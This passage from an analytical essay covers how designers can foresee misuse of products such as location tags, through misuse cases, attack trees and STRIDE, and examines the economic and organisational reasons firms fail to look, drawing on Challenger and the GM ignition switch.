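The phrase "works exactly as we designed it" rules out answers about the battery. The prompt doesn't mention stalking because a team told about it would write about it, and might never consider the thief who tags an expensive car in a car park and follows it home. Asking about "our decisions" repeats the second column. The prompt doesn't help with careless misuse, such as a toddler swallowing the battery, which would need its own premortem.

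### Misuse cases

A note that reads "an ex used it" is too vague to design against. Software engineers already wrote use cases, which describe what a system should do by listing the steps a user takes to reach a goal. Around 2000 the Norwegian researchers Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl adapted this format to create misuse cases, in which the user wants to do harm. The analyst writes down that person's goal and steps, marks which ordinary uses they exploit or threaten, and then adds functions that would hinder them. Two misuse cases for the tag might read as follows.

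*The tag in the car.* A woman has left a violent partner and moved to an address he doesn't know. He hides a tracking tag under the lining of her car boot while she is at work. That evening the map on his phone shows where she lives, and he goes there. She has never owned a tag and has no app that would detect one.

This suggests a tag that makes a noise after moving for some hours without its owner's phone nearby, and that sends a warning to any nearby phone of any brand.

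A man sews a tracking tag into his wife's handbag. They live together, so the tag comes home with her. He sees that she has been to a solicitor's office and confronts her that night.

The first design change doesn't help her, because her handbag is back beside her husband's phone every evening and the timer never runs out. To protect her, the warning would have to appear when the tag keeps travelling with somebody else's phone while the tag's owner is elsewhere, however short each journey is. It should also tell her how to switch the tag off and how the police can find out who registered it.

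It helps to write the second case after choosing a remedy for the first, because a fix designed for one victim can easily miss another. Remedies also have drawbacks. A warning that alerts a woman to a tag in her car also alerts a thief to the one in the suitcase he has just stolen, which weakens the theft protection the customer paid for. Couples who borrow each other's keys will get false alarms and may learn to ignore them. Misuse cases don't settle how much inconvenience to owners is acceptable, but they help the people deciding see whom the remedy is meant to protect.

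### Attack trees

A misuse case follows one story. An attack tree, a method that the security expert Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, sets out all the routes to one goal that the analyst can think of. The goal stands at the top and the ways of reaching it branch out below. Some branches are alternatives, so the attacker needs only one of them, while others are steps that the attacker must complete together. If each step has a cost, the analyst can work out the cheapest attack from the bottom up:

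cost of a set of alternatives = the lowest cost among them

cost of a set of required steps = the sum of their costs

Suppose a stalker wants to find out where someone lives without that person noticing, and has three options (the prices are invented). The cheapest attack is to hide a tag, which costs £30, made up of £25 for the tag and £5 for materials to muffle its speaker. Spyware for the victim's phone costs £60, and a private detective costs £400.

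Now the maker redesigns the tag so that silencing it also breaks the radio. A stalker would then need a specially modified tag, costing, say, £100. The cost of using a tag has more than tripled, but the cost of the cheapest attack has only doubled, to £60, because the stalker can switch to spyware. Making the tag even harder to abuse would not protect this victim any further, although it would spare the maker bad press. So a company that puts "abuse our tag" at the top of its attack tree will overrate its improvements more than one that starts from the harm to the victim.

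Money is a crude measure here, since effort or the risk of being caught, rather than expense, presumably deters many stalkers. Analysts can instead label the branches with time, skill or the chance of detection, though the rules for combining these values differ. A worse problem is that an attack tree looks much like the diagrams in the fault-tree experiments, where people hardly noticed that whole branches were missing.

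### STRIDE

A checklist can help with missing branches. The best-known one in software security is Microsoft's STRIDE, named after the initials of six types of threat. The analyst draws a diagram of where the system stores and sends data, then considers each type of threat for each part.

| Type of threat | Meaning | Example for a location tag |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A fake signal puts a suitcase at the wrong airport |
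| Tampering | Changing data or equipment without permission | A thief alters the record of where a tag has been |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | A customer denies having registered a tag |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to someone with no right to it | A stranger reads a traveller's location history |
| Denial of service | Stopping the system from working | A jammer hides a stolen suitcase |
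| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that one shouldn't have | A customer gets into a staff account |

The six STRIDE threats are all worth checking for, but a man who hides a tracking tag in a woman's car boot has carried out none of them. He bought and registered the tag, logged in with his own password and looked at his own map. A careful analyst might class this as information disclosure, but only after deciding that the woman has a right to control data about her movements, even though she isn't a customer and the system has no record of her. STRIDE works well for finding ways to break into a system, but much less well for finding misuse by people who use the product as it was built to work. A company can therefore complete the checklist carefully and still release a product that people can use for stalking.

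### How well threat modelling performs

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen write that STRIDE became popular before anyone had measured its cost or effectiveness. They evaluated it with 57 final-year master's students to measure how many valid threats people find per hour and how many of the threats they report are wrong. False alarms take up time that a team could spend on real threats. Missed threats matter more, but a researcher needs a complete list of threats to count them, and no such list exists for the misuse of a new product.

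An analyst can apply STRIDE to each element of the diagram or to each interaction between elements. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) found no significant difference between the two in productivity or in precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, but it couldn't show that they were equivalent. With both variants, teams found fewer repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats than threats of the other four types, much as in the original experiment. The system may have had fewer of them. If it didn't, listing a category on a checklist isn't enough to make people think of the threats that belong to it.

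The order of work may matter more. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared considering risk at the start of threat analysis in industry with leaving it until the end. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats, wrote detailed attack scenarios and discussed whether each threat was feasible. Those who left it until last found more medium and low-priority threats and finished early. The two groups were equally productive, presumably because the first group's extra findings took extra time. That time seems worthwhile for a product that might get someone killed, but a single case study can't show how widely the result applies.

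None of these studies followed a product to market to see whether threat modelling reduced harm. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) note in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* that few studies examine even how organisations use it. The case for threat modelling rests mostly on its logic and on classroom-sized tests, which justifies limiting the time and money spent on it but not skipping it.

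AI developers have been borrowing the same kinds of techniques. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power for companies trying to build AI as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. They recommend, among others, the fishbone method, in which analysts work backwards from a harm by repeatedly asking "how might that occur?", much as they would with an attack tree. They say such techniques will be obvious to risk managers in other industries and won't be sufficient for catastrophic risks from AI. They also say companies need structures to make sure the results affect decisions. The experiments in *Problems with Premortems* suggest why those structures are needed, since premortems lowered people's confidence but didn't make them more likely to act.

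*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) gives advice on identifying the misuse of AI systems, to supplement a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST. It praises the detailed instructions on "abuse cases" for web applications, but observes that guidance written in great detail for one industry can be unusable in another. A general-purpose model has users in many industries, so its developer can't rely on a list of abuse cases written for one of them.

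### Letting a language model write the scenarios

Language models have made misuse scenarios quick and easy to produce. A current model can list two hundred ways to misuse a location tag within minutes, and stalking will probably be near the top. But the model has hindsight that the original designers lacked, because its training data contains years of news about people stalking others with tags. A fair test would use a product whose misuse came to light only after the model's training had ended. The torpedo experiment offers a way to score this test. The model and a human team would receive the same product description, and a panel would rate their scenarios without knowing which came from which.

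A long list can also repeat the mistake about the 30%, by treating more reasons as better ones. At the Savannah River pace of about five and a half minutes to record each risk and agree a response, two hundred scenarios would take a team more than 18 hours, and most teams will read only the first page. If they use a model at all, they would do better to have it group similar scenarios and then rank the groups by severity themselves, with someone present who knows how abusers behave.

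## Why it can pay not to look

A premortem takes a team a few hours, but a thorough study of misuse can take months of testing and interviews. The company that commissions the study pays for all of it, while much of the benefit may go to people outside it. So even a company that is imaginative, well organised and aware of the general danger can make more money by not doing the study.

### What a study is worth, and to whom

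Suppose a study of misuse costs c. With probability p it finds a serious route to misuse, which the maker can close at a cost of F. Closing it prevents harm H, and the maker would have borne a share s of that harm through compensation, fines and lost sales. The study is then worth:

value to society = p(H − F) − c

value to the maker = p × max(sH − F, 0) − c

The second formula contains a maximum because the maker doesn't have to act on what it finds. If the fix costs more than the maker's own share of the harm, the maker leaves the route open, so the finding is worth nothing to it.

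Suppose a study costs $0.4 million and has a 2% chance of finding a route to misuse that would do $50 million of harm if left open and cost $2 million to close. On average, society gains $0.56 million from the study (2% of $48 million, less $0.4 million). If the product's maker bears 5% of the harm, closing the route saves it only $0.5 million, so it loses an average of $0.39 million by running the study (2% of $0.5 million, less $0.4 million). The maker profits on average only if it bears more than 44% of the harm. At 44%, its share is $22 million, which equals the $2 million fix plus $20 million for the 50 studies needed, on average, to find one such route.

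| Maker's share of the harm | Does it pay for the study? | Does it fix a problem that someone reports for free? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4% | No | No |
| 4% to 44% | No | Yes |
| Above 44% | Yes | Yes |

A maker that bears 5% of the harm would fix the problem if a customer or an outside researcher reported it, but won't pay for the study needed to find it. It would pay at most $10,000 for that study, whereas society should be willing to pay $960,000. A maker that bears less than 4% wouldn't fix the problem even if it got the report for free, because the fix would cost more than the maker would save. Since $10,000 covers a premortem or two, a company may be able to say truthfully that it considered misuse when it has done only the cheap part of the analysis.

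The model assumes that the study is perfect and that nobody fixes the problem without one. If the study misses four in ten dangerous routes, society's gain falls to about $0.18 million, and the maker's share has to exceed 71% before the study pays. If the maker can wait for complaints and still fix the product for $2 million after half the harm has happened, society gains only $0.1 million from an early study, and the maker's share has to exceed 80%. Releasing the product and waiting for complaints is then more reasonable than critics allow.

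Waiting is less attractive if late repairs are expensive. *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology* (Bliss, Butler and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2002 finding that correcting a software error after release costs 30 times as much as correcting it during design. At that rate the $2 million fix would cost $60 million, more than the harm it prevents, and the original assumption would be about right. But the figure is for ordinary software errors. A maker can sometimes stop a misuse with a cheap update, although an update cannot take back information a stalker already has, such as a victim's address.

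The maker must also guess p before doing the study. The fault-tree experiments suggest that a team with gaps in its list will guess too low. A maker that believes the chance is 1% when it is really 2% will pay for the study only if it expects to bear at least 84% of the harm.

### Why the maker's share is small

The rest of the harm, $47.5 million in the example, is third-party harm, meaning losses to others that the maker does not pay for.

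Customers can make a company pay for some of the harm it does them, even without going to court. Someone whose kettle gives them a shock will buy another brand next time and tell their friends. But a woman whose former partner hides a tracking tag in her car isn't the company's customer, so she can't make it pay by switching brands.

A woman stalked with a tracking tag could sue its maker, but she must first discover the tag and then show that the maker, and not only the stalker, was responsible. If a fifth of the harm leads to claims, and claimants recover a quarter of what they lost, the maker bears 5% of the total. Even if every victim sues and wins, a small company with $5 million in assets can pay for at most 10% of $50 million in harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) includes it among the field's main topics.

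If the maker had to pay for all the harm, s would be 100% and the two formulas would be identical. This is essentially Shavell's (1992) result in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. As Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) describe it in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, strict liability, under which injurers pay whether or not they were careless, gives them the right incentive to learn about the risks they create. In practice, liability is less complete, and a written finding that the maker ignores may add to its legal costs, which makes the study worth even less to it.

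### Paying for launches and growth

A company may want its staff to look for misuse and still pay them in a way that discourages it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how. In its model, a worker splits limited attention between two tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only one. Workers don't mind working up to a point, say 40 hours a week. On a fixed wage, they will divide those hours however the employer asks, because they earn the same either way.

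Now the employer adds a bonus for the measured task. Both tasks are equally tiring, but only the measured one earns the bonus, so the worker moves every hour to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless if nobody does the unmeasured part, so the best bonus is zero, even if the worker doesn't mind an uncertain income.

They use this to explain why few home renovation contracts reward the builder for finishing on time, even though renovations often run late and delays can be miserable for the owners. Contracts for commercial buildings often do include such rewards, because the work is more standardised and the buyer can check its quality. A homeowner who paid for speed would probably get it at the expense of careful work.

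Launch-date bonuses and growth targets reward results that are easy to check, such as whether the product shipped in September and how many users signed up. It's much harder to tell how well a team looked for misuse, because a week of careful thought that finds nothing leaves no more evidence than a week spent on something else. The saying "Move fast and break things" expressed a preference for speed at Facebook, now Meta.

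In less extreme cases some bonus is worthwhile. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for it, put into words, is:

best bonus per hour = (value of an hour of measured work − value of the unmeasured work it displaces) ÷ (1 + an allowance for risk)

Suppose an hour spent building features is worth $100, an hour spent on misuse is worth $150 when everyone's losses are counted, and each extra hour on features displaces half an hour on misuse. Leaving risk aside, a company that bore all the harm would offer a bonus of $25 an hour for building features. A company that bears only 5% of the harm values an hour on misuse at $7.50, so the best bonus from its own point of view is $96.25 an hour.

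Holmstrom and Milgrom assume an employer that cares about the unmeasured work, and employers who do care seem to hold back on bonuses. In the fast-food chains they discuss, managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentives on sales or profit. Franchisees, who own the long-term value of their restaurants, paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest. The chains apparently saw that a manager on commission might neglect things that mattered to the owner. If a technology company pays large bonuses for growth, then, it may not expect neglected misuse to cost it much. (It may also have copied its pay scheme from a competitor without much thought.)

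Bliss and colleagues write that many companies reward people for "writing code" and other work with local benefits, but not for considering all its effects. They blame these incentives for harms they call "willfully unforeseen". This is plausible, but their white paper gives no figures on how common such incentives are, or on whether companies with different incentives find more misuse.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person, with strong incentives, and the tasks that are hard to measure to another, with weak ones. A company could set up a misuse team on fixed salaries, with no stake in the launch date. This works only as far as the tasks are separable, and Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that a worker may always be able to trade care for speed. For example, the designer of a tracking tag still decides how loud its speaker is, even if a separate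 team tests the finished product.

### Competition

A study costs the maker more if it delays the launch. Suppose a rival takes customers worth $1 million in profit during the delay. The study now costs the maker $1.4 million, and even a maker that bears all of the harm loses $0.44 million by doing it. The study is still worth close to $0.56 million to society, less whatever customers lose by waiting, because the profit has mostly moved from one company to another. Making companies pay for all the harm they cause would therefore not be enough to make this study worthwhile to them.

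Suppose two such companies each bear all the harm from their own product. If both do the study, neither loses customers and each gains $0.56 million. But if only one does it, the other can take $1 million of that company's profit. So both skip the study and gain nothing. Both would be better off under a rule requiring it.

If two companies each bear 5% of the harm, a rule that makes testing compulsory would cost each of them $0.39 million, so they have good reason to oppose it. An industry may object to compulsory testing because its companies expect other people to bear most of the harm.

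The pressure is greatest where being first brings a lasting advantage. Bliss and colleagues describe people who oppose pausing to install guardrails on AI because they don't want to give up the strategic value of being "first past the post". In other markets a month's delay may lose an organisation very little, and competition is then a poor excuse for not looking at misuse.

### Turning down free information

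In the model so far, the maker avoids studies because they cost money. A free finding never hurts the maker, which can always ignore it. But many people turn down free information about how their choices affect others. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) reports the best-known experiment on this wilful ignorance.

One person chose between two options, A and B, which paid money to the chooser and to a stranger. There were two versions of the game:

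| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the stranger | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the stranger |
| Option B | $5 for the chooser, $5 for the stranger | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the stranger |

When people knew that their interests conflicted, 74% gave up a dollar and chose B. Other participants knew only that chance had decided which version they were playing, and could find out which for free by clicking a button. Grossman and Hua (2025) report in a review, *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, that 44% chose without finding out. Among those whose interests did conflict, the share choosing B dropped to 37%. Everyone in that group who hadn't clicked took the $6, while three-quarters of those who had clicked chose B.

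If 74% of people had simply wanted the stranger to do well, about that many should have clicked. Dana and colleagues conclude that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. As long as they don't know what A does to the stranger, they can take the $6 without feeling unfair.

Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, ruled out the possibility that people stayed ignorant just to avoid the effort of a click. They gave each chooser two folders that took the same effort to open, one that revealed the stranger's payments and one that didn't. They also arranged the payments so that not even the experimenters knew who had chosen what. Still, 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and fair choices fell from 78% to 22%. Only 27 students made choices in this experiment, so the exact percentages mean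 little.

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, gives a much better estimate. It found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they simply received it. That is less than half of the 37-point drop in the original experiment, so the original result shouldn't be quoted as typical.

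The rate of avoidance also varies widely, from 16% to 73% of participants in the 14 articles using the game that Grossman and Hua examined. Some studies, including one with Norwegian participants, found no effect. Part of what looks like wilful ignorance may be inattention. In one experiment, ignorance was most common when it was the default, less common when people had to choose actively, and least common when the default was to reveal the information. Time pressure increased ignorance.

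These experiments are only indirect evidence about companies. The participants were mostly students playing for a few dollars, and they knew exactly what they were declining to learn. A product manager has to think of the question first, and then persuade somebody to pay for the answer. Colleagues, journalists and lawyers may ask the manager about it later, but the manager may also have far more than a dollar to lose. The safest conclusion is that decent people who would have fixed a problem if shown it may avoid finding out about it. This suggests making a misuse study the default before launch, so that a manager who doesn't want one has to cancel it, though none of these experiments tested this in a company.

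Sharing a decision can also make people behave worse. *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes another version of the experiment by Dana and colleagues. Two people choose separately between the fair and the selfish option, and the selfish result happens only if both choose it. Each person's choice therefore matters only when the other has chosen selfishly, and it then decides between the same two results as before. Someone who prefers the fair result should still choose it, but people were much more likely to choose selfishly than when deciding alone. A launch that needs three signatures is similar, because the product goes out only if all three people sign, so no one person is to blame.

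### How denial spreads

People in an organisation also respond to how their colleagues treat bad news. In *Groupthink*, the economist Roland Bénabou (2013) models a group working on a joint project. Everyone sees the same warning, and each person can either accept it and stop or explain it away and carry on in hope. Carrying on in hope feels pleasant for a while but leads to bad decisions.

Denial spreads when other people's denial makes you worse off. For example, a start-up employee whose savings are in the company's shares might read a report that fraudsters are using its product on a large scale. If colleagues take the report seriously, they will fix the product and the company will probably survive, so the employee can bear to believe it. If colleagues ignore the report, believing it means accepting that the company is heading for ruin and that the employee can't prevent this alone,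 so it's more tempting to decide that the report is wrong. The employee then ignores it too, which makes things worse for everybody else. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

Sometimes your colleagues' optimism helps you, as when teammates keep trying in a match the team will probably lose. Their denial then makes the bad news easier to face, so you have less need to deny it yourself.

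Bénabou gives an exact condition for a group to be able to settle into either realism or denial after the same warning. With the letters changed, it is:

(1 − q)(G − B) < d × (−B)

Here q is the probability, before any news arrives, that things are going well. G is the project's value per person if they are, and B is its value per person if they aren't and everyone carries on anyway. The parameter d measures how much each person's outcome depends on what colleagues do, from 0 (not at all) towards 1 (almost entirely). The left side measures the ordinary temptation to believe good news, and the right side measures the damage from colleagues' denial.

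Suppose the probability q that things are going well is 0.9, G is 10, B is −20 and d is 0.8. The left side is 3 and the right side is 16, so the condition holds, and the group may settle on either response if its members value hope neither too little nor too much. If B is only −1, the left side is 1.1 and the right side is 0.8, so the group has a single stable response. Serious misuse is often rare but disastrous, and such problems are the most dangerous in this respect, because a high q makes the left side small and a very negative B makes the right side large.

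But B includes only losses to members of the group. If misuse harms strangers and the staff keep their jobs and savings, B may not be negative, and then the condition can't hold. The staff can carry on without denying anything, because the news isn't bad for them. Contagious denial therefore better explains why companies ignored misuse that could have destroyed them than why they ignored misuse that harmed only outsiders.

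This complicates any attempt to raise the maker's share of the harm. A larger share makes a study more worthwhile, but it also makes bad news more frightening to the maker's employees. Bénabou finds that worse news can make people more realistic, because their own mistakes then hurt them more, but that it can also push a previously realistic group into denial if its members' fates are closely tied.

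In a second version of the model, people choose whether to learn the news at all, so nobody has to forget it or explain it away. If their colleagues' ignorance exposes them to large risks, they become more afraid to find out, so ignorance spreads in the same way. This version is closer to a company that never commissions a study of misuse. Workers can lose their jobs because of a manager's mistakes, while an over-optimistic worker does the manager little harm, so workers tend to adopt the manager's realism or denial much more than the manager adopts theirs.

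The evidence for the model is stronger for individuals than for organisations. Bénabou cited experiments in which people adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news about their own intelligence, and some paid not to learn their exact score. For organisations, the evidence was mostly case studies and official inquiries, and Bénabou acknowledged that there was no formal study yet. The cases include Enron and the space shuttle disasters, and famous failures like these are not a representative sample of organisations.

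Mid-level managers who worked on mortgage securities before the 2008 crash were more likely to buy homes at the peak than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. They would hardly have done so if they had known that prices would collapse, which suggests denial rather than silence. An investigator of misuse could similarly ask whether a product's designers gave it to their own children. If they did, they probably believed it was safe.

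A group in denial will not welcome someone who warns it, so Bénabou argues for protecting dissenters before there is any bad news to suppress.

### When looking pays

Some companies pay for studies that the 5% maker would refuse, and reputation may be one reason. In the original example, the study pays for itself once the maker stands to lose more than $22 million. If legal claims account for $2.5 million of that, lost sales from a scandal must exceed $19.5 million. A well-known company could plausibly lose that much, but an unknown start-up has few sales to lose. Reputation also gives a company a reason to look only if the public can connect the harm with its product. A victim who finds a tag in her car can read the maker's name on it, but someone cheated by a fake email will rarely learn which program wrote it.

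Insurers are another possible source of pressure, although insurance can also weaken a maker's incentive to study misuse. Suppose a maker bears 50% of the harm and would gain $60,000 by doing the study. If it buys a policy that covers 80% of its losses, its share of the harm falls to 10%, and it would lose $340,000 by doing the study. But the study would save the insurer $400,000 in expected claims. The insurer could offer to cut the premium by $370,000 if the maker did the study, and both would be better off.

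That bargain depends on the insurer being able to check that the study happened and was any good. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, a cautious company doesn't know whether its activity is dangerous but can find out for free. Finding out lets it choose better precautions, but also exposes it to whatever costs the answer brings. Insurance can protect companies that stay ignorant against that uncertainty, so ignorance may be worth more to them than knowledge. Bajtelsmit and Thistle add that insurers usually renew policies every year and can charge more after losses, which restores some of the incentive to find out. The people in charge may feel little of that incentive, however. One study the paper cites found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors had to pay from their own pockets.

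An insurer also has no reason to worry about harm its customer would never have to pay for. If the maker bears 5% of the harm, the expected claims from the misuse in the example are $50,000, even under a policy that covers everything. Neither the maker nor its insurer would spend $400,000 to avoid them.

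## How warnings are lost inside an organisation

Even a company with good reasons to learn about misuse relies on its employees to report it. The first person to notice is often junior and may be several levels below the person who could stop a release.

Suppose a woman calls the company that makes the luggage tracker. She has found a tag in her car, and her former partner keeps turning up wherever she goes. The support agent writes this down, but a supervisor files the call under "returns and complaints" because the form has no category for people who aren't customers. An analyst's weekly summary mentions "three contacts about unwanted tracking". The product manager, busy with a new model, tells the director that feedback is good apart from a few privacy queries. Nobody has lied, but the director doesn't know that a man used the tag to stalk his former partner.

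If each of these four people passes on a warning with its meaning intact 80% of the time, it reaches the director 41% of the time. At 60% each, the figure is 13%. A second route with the same odds would raise the 41% to 65%, but only if the two routes fail independently, which is unlikely if the same manager discourages both.

### When everyone has seen the warning

A warning can also reach many people without any of them acting on it. Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to feel less obliged to act when other people could act instead. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated it in 1968 with students who sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. One voice, a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Among students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening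 and 31% of those who thought four were.

Later research has qualified this. A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues found a weaker effect in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) studied security footage of public fights and arguments and found that at least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten. But an early report of misuse seldom looks like an emergency, and when it arrives as a routine email copied to twelve people, each of them can reasonably assume that somebody else is dealing with it.

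### Why people keep quiet

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken (2000) used the term "organisational silence" for situations where employees widely withhold concerns about problems at work. They traced it to managers who fear negative feedback and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers keep decisions to themselves and set up few ways for staff to report problems, so staff conclude that speaking up is useless or dangerous.

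Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken's 2000 paper "Organizational Silence" was theoretical. In 2003 they and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, 85% of whom had at least once kept quiet to a boss about something they thought important. The most common reason was fear of making a bad impression. Because the 85% includes people who kept quiet only once, the interviews don't show how often serious warnings are lost.

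The opposite condition is psychological safety, which Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School defines as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake. In a 1990s study of hospital nursing units, Edmondson expected the better-led units to make fewer drug errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. The most likely explanation was that their nurses hid fewer errors. If that is right, a product team may have no misuse reports because its members are afraid to make them. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturer, Edmondson found that teams with more psychological safety asked for help and discussed errors more, and that teams that did so performed better. These are correlations, and success may itself make a team feel safe.

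Managers may explain away the evidence of staff who do speak up. Boxes and Arrows' *We Tried To Warn You, Part 1*, an essay for designers based on experience rather than data, describes how people on large projects treat late findings about users as threats and dismiss them as the analyst's interpretation. Its main example is a company that spent most of a decade on a retail system that customers then didn't adopt.

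### Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA against launching Challenger the next morning because of the cold. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and hot gas had damaged some of them on earlier flights. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it after a private discussion. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

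A group can come to treat repeated warning signs as acceptable because nothing has yet gone badly wrong, even if no one breaks a rule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Damage to one of the shuttle's O-rings first appeared in 1981, although the design did not allow for it. Engineers studied the damage, decided that the joint still had a safe margin, and saw the shuttle fly again and return. Over the following years they accepted more damage on the same reasoning. Vaughan disagreed with the many people who had concluded that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

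Vaughan's other main idea was structural secrecy. The division of work, official procedures and the volume of paper can keep information from people who need it, even when nobody is hiding it. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the engineers' initial advice.

The commission also found that managers that evening had compared the temperatures only of flights with damaged O-rings. Damage had occurred in both warm and cold weather, so this comparison made the danger hard to see. When the commission included the flights without damage, all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, against three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. Leaving out the uneventful cases misleads engineers before an accident as well as investigators after one.

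The main criticism of Vaughan's account is that it excuses people who understood the danger. Six months before the accident, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that the joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". During the private discussion, a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. That sounds like someone overruling a warning he had received. Vaughan answers that the managers sincerely thought the joint was an acceptable risk, as the engineers had when they supported earlier flights. Vaughan seems convincing about the years before the launch, but the critics seem right about the final evening.

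Engineers also tolerate small anomalies all the time, usually correctly, and a single famous disaster can't show how often that goes wrong.

### The General Motors ignition switch

The ignition switch that General Motors (GM) put in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars is unusually well documented, because prosecutors, a regulator, Congress and the company's own lawyers have all examined it. The problem was a defect rather than misuse, since drivers were using their cars as GM intended and the switch was weaker than GM's own specification required. But the way warnings moved through the company is relevant to misuse too.

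The key in some GM cars turned so easily that a knee or a heavy key ring could knock it from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. In a statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), GM admitted that tests in 2001 and early 2002 had shown that the switch fell short of the required turning force of 15 newton-centimetres. The engineer in charge, who was "tired of the switch from hell" and didn't want to delay production, told the supplier to carry on.

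Complaints began almost as soon as the cars went on sale. By November 2004, when GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries, its engineers knew that the cars could stall on the road. But they did not class stalling as a safety problem. Anton Valukas, the former federal prosecutor whom GM's board hired to investigate, told Congress that they had treated it as a matter of "customer convenience" (transcript in House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016).

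The label mattered because fixes for convenience problems are subject to cost limits. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) quotes Valukas's finding that the switch got less attention as a result, and that costs affected the repair when they should have been "immaterial". GM closed the first inquiry in March 2005 because no remedy made "an acceptable business case". It later rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. Valukas also could not rule out that cost-cutting at the company had a wider influence, according to the news story *'The GM nod,' 'The GM salute' and a clash of cultures* (2014).

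One of the committees that considered the switch included engineers from every part of the vehicle so that they could spot effects on other systems. Yet according to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), a presentation to it on 1 March 2005 listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself. The engineers investigating the stalls did not realise that turning the key also disabled the airbags, although some GM employees had understood this by 2001. This is structural secrecy in Vaughan's sense, since the people making the decision lacked a crucial fact that others in the company knew.

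However, ignorance about the airbags doesn't explain everything. The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance argued at the time that a sudden loss of power steering and brakes was a potential safety problem in itself, so cost shouldn't matter. Colleagues disagreed, and the manager lost the argument. In June 2005 two safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could switch the car off. GM told the press that this was not a safety concern, and a Cleveland newspaper said it was "pretty funny to hear somebody pretend" that it wasn't.

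GM also advised drivers to take unnecessary items off their key rings. In doing so, it treated an ordinary bunch of keys as close to misuse and left customers to deal with the problem.

GM kept treating its faulty ignition switch as a non-safety problem after the reasons for doing so no longer held. In March 2010 it recalled Cobalts over an unrelated steering fault and accepted that losing power steering was, on its own, a safety defect. The ignition switch caused the same loss, along with other failures, but GM did not recall it for another four years.

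### Committees without an owner

Valukas wrote that GM's faulty ignition switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees", quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), and that it was nearly impossible to identify anyone who had made a decision. Employees called it the "GM nod" when everybody in a meeting agreed to a plan, left the room and did nothing, as described in The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*. They called it the "GM salute" when people crossed their arms and pointed outwards at others.

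In 2007 the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked GM why so many airbags were failing to inflate. GM's product investigators put the question on the agenda for the first stage of the recall process and didn't follow it up. An engineer who worked with the company's lawyers began keeping a chart of the crashes. Valukas told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that nothing else happened for about two years.

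People outside GM connected the ignition switch with the airbag failures sooner than the company did. A police officer in Wisconsin made the connection in February 2007, after a crash that killed two teenagers. Researchers at Indiana University made it in April and cited GM's own bulletin to dealers about the switch. One congressman said that the officer's report sat in GM's legal files for about six years and that only a legal assistant had opened it.

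In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger version but kept the same part number, and later denied making any relevant change. GM's investigators could see that newer cars didn't have the airbag problem, but not why. According to *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), they learned why only in 2013, after an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took the switches apart and compared them.

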